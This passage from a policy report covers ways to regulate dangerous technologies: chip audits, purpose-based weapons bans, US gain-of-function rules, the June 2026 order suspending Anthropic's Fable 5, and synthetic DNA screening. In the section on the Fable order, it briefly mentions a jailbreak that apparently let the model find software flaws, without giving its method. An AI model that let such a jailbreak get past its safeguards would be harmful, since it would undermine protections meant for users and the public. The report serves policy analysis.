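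The audit resembles a material balance, since every hour of chip time must be accounted for. Its weak point is classifying those hours, because Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot precisely define capabilities research, and much safety work also makes models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, which they think is probably not enough. They would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

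Whether any single country could begin alone is also in dispute. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue for starting with American law. They expect that slowing the American frontier would slow China too, because Chinese firms would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. If they are right, the usual objection that China would overtake the US is weaker, though the US lead of about six months leaves little room for error.

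Counting chips can therefore show which companies are able to train the largest models and make a secret project of that size difficult. It cannot keep developers from reaching a given capability for long, because the number of chips required keeps falling. If the method works at all, it becomes less useful with each year of delay, which is a problem both for those who dismiss a pause and for those who rely on one.

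The tools for verification hardly exist yet. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers working on them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, but they still recommend that the United States speed up work on verification, so that governments that distrust each other could rely on it if they ever wanted an agreement.

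## Banning purposes and narrow activities instead of the whole technology

Counting plutonium or chips shows what someone has, but not what they intend to do with it. Governments can instead regulate conduct. They can ban a purpose and leave the tools legal, as the biological and chemical weapons treaties do. They can also ban one activity within a field and allow the rest, as the United States did in July 2026 with certain experiments on pathogens. Either way, hospitals and industry keep the technology, and the difficulty is finding out whether anyone has broken the rule.

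### The general-purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Under Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people, justifies both the type and the amount. Lawyers call this rule the general-purpose criterion, although the treaty does not use the phrase. The rule applies whatever the agent's origin or method of production, and the treaty contains no list of forbidden germs. Article I also bans weapons and equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

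Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans purposes through its definition of a chemical weapon. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently. Every toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical attack, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in an artillery shell. The ban also covers toxic chemicals outside the treaty's three schedules, which only determine what members must declare and what inspectors may visit.

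The condition on type and quantity makes it possible to judge intentions partly from evidence. A vaccine company can justify having a few vials of anthrax bacteria, because it has to test its product against them, but not several tonnes. The quantity test is weaker for living agents, because a small stock can multiply into a large one.

Because the rule depends on purpose, it covers a new agent as soon as someone makes it. It applied to the Novichok nerve agents before they were added to a schedule, and it would apply to a toxin designed by software next year. BWC members confirmed at their 2016 review conference that Article I covers all relevant developments in the life sciences. Article I has not needed amendment in half a century, whereas the training threshold of 10²⁶ operations began to look dated within a few years.

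The Biological Weapons Convention leaves much about defensive research unsettled. Article I bans development but does not mention research, and states may study dangerous agents to defend against them. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials regarded this as lawful defensive work, but critics replied that Washington would have accused any rival that did the same of violating the treaty.

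### How national law carries the ban out

A treaty binds governments, so each government has to extend the ban to the people under its jurisdiction. Article IV of the BWC requires members to do this, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires criminal penalties. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state, including those outside the treaties, to outlaw such weapons in private hands.

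Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974 copies the treaty's wording and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The United States made it a crime in 1990 to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, so prosecutors had to prove what the owner had planned. After the attacks of 2001, Congress added a lesser offence of possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies, so prosecutors can now bring a case without evidence of a plot.

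A rule this broad can also reach too far. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the door and letterbox of a woman who had had an affair with her husband. The woman burned her thumb, and federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Read literally, the law covered what she had done. In 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the conviction, with most of the justices holding that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover ordinary local assaults. A purpose test leaves prosecutors and courts to judge which substances matter, a question that a list would settle in advance.

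### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the BWC's three official custodians, committed the worst known breach of the treaty. After signing it in 1972, the country expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Almost everything they used had a peaceful explanation, because vaccine plants also need fermenters, freeze-dryers and containment laboratories. Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

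In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States accused it in 1980 of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but several respected American scientists found the meat explanation plausible, and the dispute went on for more than a decade. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, where their hosts presented the work as vaccine research and defence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to investigate on site only after this admission. It showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow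 strip downwind of the plant.

The existing ban was enough to condemn all of this, but there was no way to establish the facts. The BWC has no inspectors, and its remedy for a suspected breach is a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 2022 Russia became the first country to use that procedure, with allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate. Russia had agreed to mutual visits with the United States and Britain in 1992, but the arrangement lapsed within a few years without opening Russia's military biological sites.

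The treaty was supposed to end weapons programmes like Moscow's, but it had only a modest effect. Moscow had to hide its weapons, so it could not openly threaten anyone with them, and exposure gave other states legal grounds to demand that the work stop.

### The talks on verification

BWC members spent six years drafting an inspection protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001. US officials argued that visits would miss real cheats while exposing biodefence work and company secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe much the same trade-off. Since 2001, members have relied on annual information exchanges that many of them skip, and on a support unit with a handful of staff.

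A working group set up in 2022 is now considering compliance and verification again, as one of seven topics. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group had five negotiating days left to finish its report after its second-to-last session in August. It made the clearest progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science, including how often the mechanism should report. Members remained divided over transfer controls, with some wanting easier access to biological materials and others defending their right to refuse exports. The group's recommendations go to a review conference in 2027. Even a favourable outcome there would probably only start negotiations on an inspection system, so the ban will remain without inspectors for some years.

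### A purpose that shows in the product

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, but image generation in general remains legal. It applies to systems built to make the banned images and to general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

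The purpose is much easier to establish here than it was at Biopreparat. An app of this kind has to advertise what it does to find customers, regulators can test it, and the victims have a reason to complain. The duty to take reasonable steps also lets regulators examine a large company's safeguards instead of having to prove what it intended. Enforcement will be harder against sellers outside the EU and against individuals who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can block the images. The ban is too new for anyone to know how often regulators will use it.

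### The US policy on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, and the dispute is over experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people, animals or crops. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the White House issued on 28 July 2026, forbids federal funding for such experiments at home and abroad. The policy sorts research into four groups.

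| Research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function: seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and could have significant negative consequences for society | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function: could potentially lead to one of those outcomes | Allowed if an independent review finds that it is not in the prohibited group |
| Work abroad involving a country, institution or person "of concern" | Prohibited |
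| Other risky work in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of the institution |

The seven outcomes are effects, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, defeating vaccines or treatments, changing which hosts it infects, or bringing back an extinct agent. A footnote adds mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise these organisms.

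The lead scientist must first attest in writing whether a proposal falls into either gain-of-function group. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution weighs the risks with the scientist and drafts a plan to contain them. A single government-wide review body then has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation to the funding agency. It may also audit up to a quarter of each year's attestations that a project carries no such risk. Scientists whose work unexpectedly falls into either group must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to report can lose their grant and their eligibility for federal life-science money for up to five years. A false certification may also expose an institution to a fraud claim under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts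 Certain International Projects* (2026).

Earlier rules listed pathogens by name. The policy issued in September 2014 covered 15, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*. In 2024 the Biden administration replaced the short list with broader categories, according to the American Society for Clinical Pathology's news summary *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). The new version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but President Trump ordered a replacement the day before.

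A list misses a harmless organism that an experiment makes dangerous. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues accidentally produced a mouse virus that killed vaccinated animals, and a list of human pathogens would not have included it. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the change because lists could never anticipate everything that biology might produce. He notes that most of the seven outcomes appeared in the 2004 Fink report, more than twenty years before the policy. Designers of function-based screening for DNA orders have followed similar reasoning.

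The BWC's general-purpose criterion permits sincere vaccine research because of its purpose, but reviewers applying the funding policy consider what an experiment might produce. Good intentions do not exempt an experiment, although reviewers may weigh its contribution to medicines. This test does not require officials to determine a laboratory's purpose, which they failed to do in the Soviet case. They must instead forecast results, and their forecasts depend on how they interpret phrases such as "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences".

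Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told *Science* that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Much will depend on guidance that federal agencies have 180 days from July to issue. Until it arrives, projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) flagged in June 2025 remain suspended (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

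The policy's prohibition covers only federally funded work. Universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages institutions that take none to adopt similar reviews. The White House acknowledges that a complete ban would need new legislation. The policy does not cover most purely computational work, so the prohibition generally applies to an AI-designed organism only once somebody proposes to make it.

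### The 18-day ban on Fable

The American government's attempt to restrict an AI model in June 2026 began with a much broader restriction. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

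Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the company had to switch the models off for all customers to be sure of complying. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. The order restricted access by nationality, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones.

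The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood it to be about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable find flaws in software. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the public record contains little of the government's side. More than a hundred security and technology executives also asked for a reversal of the order, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

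On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests to Fable and pass them to a weaker model. The dispute therefore ended with a limit on certain uses, similar to what a narrow prohibition would have imposed.

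While the ban was in force, officials took a softer approach with a competitor, asking OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

### The request to pause cryptography research

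The companies' statements give only a partial account of what happened in December. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

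*The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and communications-security agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their AI cryptography research. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* adds that the agency wanted any such work confined to small, defined teams that coordinate with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress, and that it is unclear whether every company paused. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

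In their joint statement, the companies neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. They defended continued testing, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. But they limited access to the findings, withheld their methods and promised safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly published AI-discovered attacks on two algorithms in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected systems in use.

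A pause on cryptanalysis is hard to define because attack and defence involve the same work. Cryptographers trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so banning those attempts would also remove the evidence that a cipher is safe. Controlling who learns the results, and when, interferes less with this work. It can give users time to move to newer standards, but it cannot stop another laboratory from discovering the same result.

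### Which prohibitions have held

Two older restrictions have been around long enough to judge. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until the risks had been assessed. Laboratories are generally thought to have complied, and safety rules replaced the pause, first from a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, and then from the NIH in 1976. In 1995 governments agreed to a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, while armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs. The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have blinded enemy soldiers with such a weapon in war since then.

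In both cases the forbidden activity was specific, and the people who gave it up lost little. Biologists expected to resume their experiments under safer conditions, and armies had other ways to disable an opponent. National bans on heritable genome editing also leave the rest of genetic medicine alone. The Fable order, by contrast, placed a large burden on millions of users to deal with one kind of request, and if Anthropic was right about competing models, attackers could get most of what it withheld elsewhere.

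Enforcement power matters too, but it did not save the Fable order, which the government could impose within hours. It seems to help most when the authority controls something the regulated person continually needs and can recognise a breach without knowing that person's intentions. A funding agency has this kind of power over a university, as does a European regulator over a company that wants European customers. As far as the public record shows, the NSA relied only on a request, and outsiders cannot check whether the companies honoured it.

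These bans may have succeeded simply because few governments or scientists badly wanted what was banned. If so, blinding lasers and the short pause in 1974 offer little guidance on AI research or cryptography, where the incentives to continue are strong. The gain-of-function policy should be a better test. Some scientists fear that it will block useful work, and a company that takes no federal money can still pay for experiments that the government will not fund.

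## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers who want to turn a computer design into an organism often begin by ordering custom DNA. They upload a sequence to a supplier's website, and the DNA arrives by post some days later. For nearly twenty years the US government left the screening of orders and customers largely to the companies. On 5 November 2026 it adopted a policy under which a federal agency will test whether the screening works.

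### From a file to a molecule

Older biosecurity rules control samples and equipment. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026), by Hofman-Bang, Nielsen and colleagues at Denmark's national biosecurity centre, traces these rules to the state weapons programmes of the twentieth century, which used a small set of known agents in specialised facilities. Governments responded by listing pathogens and equipment and licensing the people who held them. Lack of skill also limited misuse. Iraq made agents in bulk but struggled to spread them reliably. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but repeatedly failed to obtain and use dangerous strains in the early 1990s.

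DNA synthesis weakens controls on virus samples, because a laboratory that has a virus's sequence may no longer need a sample. The researchers who built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 needed more than two years. By 2017 another team had built horsepox virus, whose genome is nearly thirty times as long, in under six months.

DNA sequences are as easy to copy as encryption software, and public databases hold vast numbers of them. But turning a sequence into physical DNA still takes chemicals, precise machines and usually a delivery address. The supplier learns what the customer wants and who the customer is. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026), a review of American screening policy, cites an evaluation of more than 200 other physical chokepoints whose evaluators decided to put more effort into synthesis.

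Screening DNA orders is a looser chokepoint than the one for AI chips. A Geneva non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), has mapped more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of them visibly screen orders. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that firms with roughly 80% of global capacity screen voluntarily. Both figures can be right, because a few large firms make most of the DNA and some small ones may screen without advertising it.

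Some work also involves no DNA order to screen. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that biologists have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*.

### One order, step by step

Suppose the team with the AI-designed tumour antibody orders the gene for the longer of its two protein chains, about 1,350 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA). The supplier's software checks the gene for sequences of concern, which are stretches linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. It compares short, overlapping windows of the gene, each perhaps 50 nucleotides long, with databases of known sequences. An antibody gene should contain no sequences of concern, so the supplier confirms the customer's identity and makes the DNA.

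A vaccine laboratory's order may take longer because many vaccines contain a protein from the virus they protect against, and the gene for that protein can match a sequence from a controlled agent. The software flags the order and an employee takes over. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to manufacture the sequence. For a riskier order, the supplier can ask to see a licence or contact the institution's biosafety officer, who oversees laboratory safety there.

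Checking customers is difficult. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, notes that watchlists of suspected terrorists and sanctioned people differ between countries, and that a dangerous customer may work at a respectable institution. Governments could license every buyer, but she thinks this would severely restrict the market. Existing checks can be weak. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which nearly all the suppliers filled orders that should have prompted questions, placed by a fictitious organisation with no laboratory.

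The employee can approve the order, ask for more information, refuse it or refer it to the authorities. If the employee only refuses the order, investigators and other suppliers don't learn about it, so newer rules also call for reports.

Finally, the supplier keeps a record of each order, so if a dangerous agent turns up later, investigators can search for whoever ordered matching DNA. The *Open Letter* to American legislators, published in the trade magazine GEN (2026), argues that customers who know about the records will also be less likely to attempt misuse. But the records contain companies' unpublished designs, so a leak could be expensive. *Closing the implementation gap* (Peresson and Stadler, 2026) recommends limits on the personal data that suppliers collect and on how long they keep it.

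### Why almost every flag is a false alarm

Harmful orders are rare, so even an accurate screener produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that suppliers receive a million orders a year and ten of them are harmful. A screener that flags 99% of harmful orders and 1% of harmless ones would flag about ten harmful orders and 10,000 harmless ones.

harmful orders flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

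harmless orders flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

share of flags that are real = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001

About one in a thousand flagged orders is harmful. Nobody knows how many harmful orders suppliers receive in practice. If there were only one in the million instead of ten, about one in ten thousand flagged orders would be harmful. The table shows results for different screeners, with the number of harmful orders fixed at ten.

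| Screening method | Harmful orders flagged (of 10) | Harmless orders flagged | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 99% of harmful and 1% of harmless orders | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flags 99.9% of harmful and 1% of harmless orders | 9.99 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Flags 99% of harmful and 3% of harmless orders | 9.9 | 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Flags 99% of harmful and 0.1% of harmless orders | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
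| First screener, then staff who clear 99% of the harmless flags and, by mistake, 10% of the harmful ones | 8.9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |

Catching more harmful orders barely changes the ratio, because there are only ten to catch. Reducing false alarms improves it almost proportionally. Staff review improves it most in this example, but misses one more harmful order.

Many of these false alarms would come from correct matches, such as when a vaccine laboratory orders DNA that matches a controlled virus. Better matching can't clear such an order, but information about the customer can, so suppliers need to check both the sequence and the customer.

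At half an hour each, 10,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours, nearly a year's work for three employees. Gronvall told KPBS (2019), an American public broadcaster, that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed, and that any near match took up a highly paid employee's time. Staff who clear a thousand harmless orders for every dangerous one may also stop looking carefully. Some airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to keep screeners alert, and DNA suppliers could use test orders for the same purpose.

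### From industry practice to federal rules

In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* ordered a fragment of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a private address. That December a US federal advisory board recommended that the government focus on orders for synthetic DNA. Companies had begun to check orders themselves, and in 2009 several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol.

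Some specialists wanted to leave screening to industry. *Double-Edged DNA*, an early essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations were slow to write and hard to change as the technology advanced, while voluntary guidelines encouraged by government could adapt.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended a "best match" test in its first guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010). Under this test, a supplier flags a sequence if its closest known relative belongs to a controlled agent. The consortium's members instead had a person read the whole list of similar sequences. Critics thought a single automatic result was too limited, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. HHS acknowledged the criticism but answered that it would be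 hard to write clear, consistent criteria for when a person should step in.

Companies that screened voluntarily were at a commercial disadvantage, because those that skipped it saved money. In 2019, Gronvall proposed requiring everyone with federal research money to buy from companies that followed the guidelines, which would turn screening into an advantage. HHS published broader guidance in 2023, which covered RNA and benchtop synthesizers and recommended the 50-nucleotide window. The Biden administration then took much the same approach as Gronvall in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which directed funding agencies to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed its practices. Suppliers attested to their own compliance and could choose their own software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

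After taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the executive order behind the framework, which left its future in doubt. In May he ordered a stronger version within 90 days, but the new policy took 18 months. Meanwhile, the old framework's standard was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance suppliers needed to apply the stricter standard.

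### From resemblance to function

The October change altered the definition of a sequence of concern. Until then, the framework asked suppliers to flag a sequence if its best match belonged to an agent on the federal control lists, unless an unlisted organism carried an identical sequence. Suppliers checked windows of 200 nucleotides.

Screening orders by their similarity to sequences from listed organisms produces both false alarms and misses. A dangerous bacterium shares many routine genes with harmless relatives, such as those it uses to digest sugar, so a match may not indicate danger. The method also misses harmful genes from unlisted organisms. A study in *Science* found in October 2025 that AI-redesigned sequences weaken similarity matching further, although screening companies had shipped fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India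 can make it affordable*.

A function-based test checks whether a sequence contributes to disease or toxicity, whatever organism it came from. Research funders made a similar change when they replaced lists of pathogens with lists of dangerous outcomes. Zakaria and colleagues describe how screening has moved towards testing function. The first American rules covered sequences unique to regulated agents, and later guidance focused on the genes that make those agents harmful. The most advanced approaches try to recognise any sequences with equivalent functions, including AI-designed ones.

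Judging sequences by their function should remove some false alarms, because a bacterium's routine genes would no longer be flagged. But it is much harder than comparing sequences, because biologists do not know what many genes do, and a gene's effect can depend on the organism that carries it. Suppliers also need a shared definition of which functions are a concern, or two of them may reach different decisions about the same order. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, an industry and research group, is developing one, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. measurement agency, has built test data for comparing screening software.

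Berman notes that shortening the screening window to flag any 50-nucleotide match may catch more risks but also flags more harmless orders. Screening tools could also be misused. Hofman-Bang and colleagues expect that screening will need AI that can predict the effect of an unfamiliar sequence, and acknowledge that such a tool would have a high potential for misuse. Peresson and Stadler see a similar risk in a central database of sequences of concern, and propose that the EU restrict access to each entry according to its sensitivity.

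### The policy of 5 November 2026

The new American policy, known as NSTM-6, replaces the 2024 framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, sets out its terms in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. To be certified to sell DNA, RNA or benchtop synthesizers to federally funded researchers, a supplier must:

- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified
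- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full force in October 2027.

The largest change from 2024 is that suppliers no longer certify their own screening. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list and algorithm that define sequences of concern, and test both the screeners and the suppliers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. He is less sure that NIST will get the money to do so much work in so little time, and under the policy NIST's duties depend on available funding.

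Reporting will also become more systematic, with verified screeners reporting flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI and suppliers reporting concerns they cannot resolve. If agents received every flag, they would face the same thousand-to-one ratio as suppliers while knowing less about the customers. The reporting procedures are therefore important, but NIST has yet to standardise them.

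The penalties apply to buyers of the DNA and resemble those for gain-of-function research. Buyers can lose their funding, be barred from federal money for up to five years, and face fraud claims. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the policy but finds some key terms vague and expects it to add greatly to biosafety officers' work.

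Benchtop synthesizers need a different control because their owners can make DNA without ordering it. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but not each job they ran. NSTM-6 requires a machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, but allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Gronvall objects that this requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to exchange or buy back older ones but does not require them to.

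The importance of older machines is uncertain. ChinaTalk describes benchtop synthesizers as "not yet magic pathogen printers" and thinks commercial suppliers can still make longer DNA at lower cost. That advantage could shrink as the machines improve. Peresson and Stadler want manufacturers to log who uses a machine, where and how often, so that unusual use or tampering can be detected even without inspecting the sequences. They propose adding updated software or external screening modules to older machines where possible, and having institutions check requests where it is not.

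### Buyers outside the federal system

NSTM-6 does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. It mentions encouraging suppliers to apply it to all orders, but NTI finds nothing in the policy that would make this happen. Mehta and Hopkins cite an estimate that the federal government funds about 75% of American life-science research. The share of DNA orders under the policy could be considerably lower, since pharmaceutical companies and their contractors are among the main buyers. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen all orders, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

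This explains why suppliers ask for regulation. Gammack calls the consortium's protocol "largely an honor system" and says that a supplier that skips screening may win an order that a careful one turns away. The June open letter widened support well beyond the industry, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, life scientists, security specialists and former White House officials. Two policy institutes, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised it.

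The signers asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that another industry would pay for. But people argued for screening long before AI companies supported it, and the signers wrote in the letter that the case for it does not depend on any particular view of AI.

S. 3741 is one of two bills that would extend screening to private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene-synthesis suppliers screen their orders and customers, create a test programme at NIST for new biosecurity tools, and order a review of existing federal powers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis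 Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill covers every supplier selling to American customers and provides for audits and adversarial testing.

The House bill, H.R. 10197, also has support from both parties. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) gives the bill's purpose as improving the security of synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", a scope that does not depend on research grants. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

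NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills. Its preferred law would cover resellers and manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers as well as suppliers, including their sales to foreign customers. Commerce would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would have authority to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. A law would be harder to undo than NSTM-6, which a later administration can revise. Both bills lapse if the present Congress does not pass them before it ends in January 2027.

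Legislators in California and New York have also introduced bills on screening. The open letter's signers encourage states to adopt requirements that follow existing federal and industry guidelines. Gammack gives California credit but warns that differing state rules would be hard to administer and easy to get around.

The estimated cost of a general requirement is modest. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites a British analysis in which every £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits, and notes that free screening software has reduced the cost for suppliers. For the EU, Peresson and Stadler cite a study by the research institute RAND Europe, which estimated that mandatory screening would avoid about €6 of losses for every €1 spent. It would bring benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €193 million from voluntary measures.

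No known attack has used synthetic DNA, so the benefits in these ratios rest on assumptions about how likely one is and how often screening would prevent it. The comparison between mandatory and voluntary rules is probably more reliable than either total, since both estimates share many of the same assumptions. The totals also do not show who pays. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, and that poorly designed rules could protect large suppliers from competition. They recommend public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers do not have to build their own systems.

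Screening would probably not slow drug development much. ChinaTalk points out that ordering DNA takes days while developing a medicine takes years. Delayed orders could still be a nuisance to laboratories, particularly those that study dangerous pathogens and so trigger flags often.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would regulate sellers directly instead of relying on research grants.

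| | Who has to screen | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Suppliers that sell to recipients of federal life-science funding | Buyers can lose federal funding for up to five years | Policy issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| **European Union** | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
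| **United Kingdom** | Nobody, but guidance recommends it | None | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| **China** | Nobody, but some large suppliers do | None | No national requirement |

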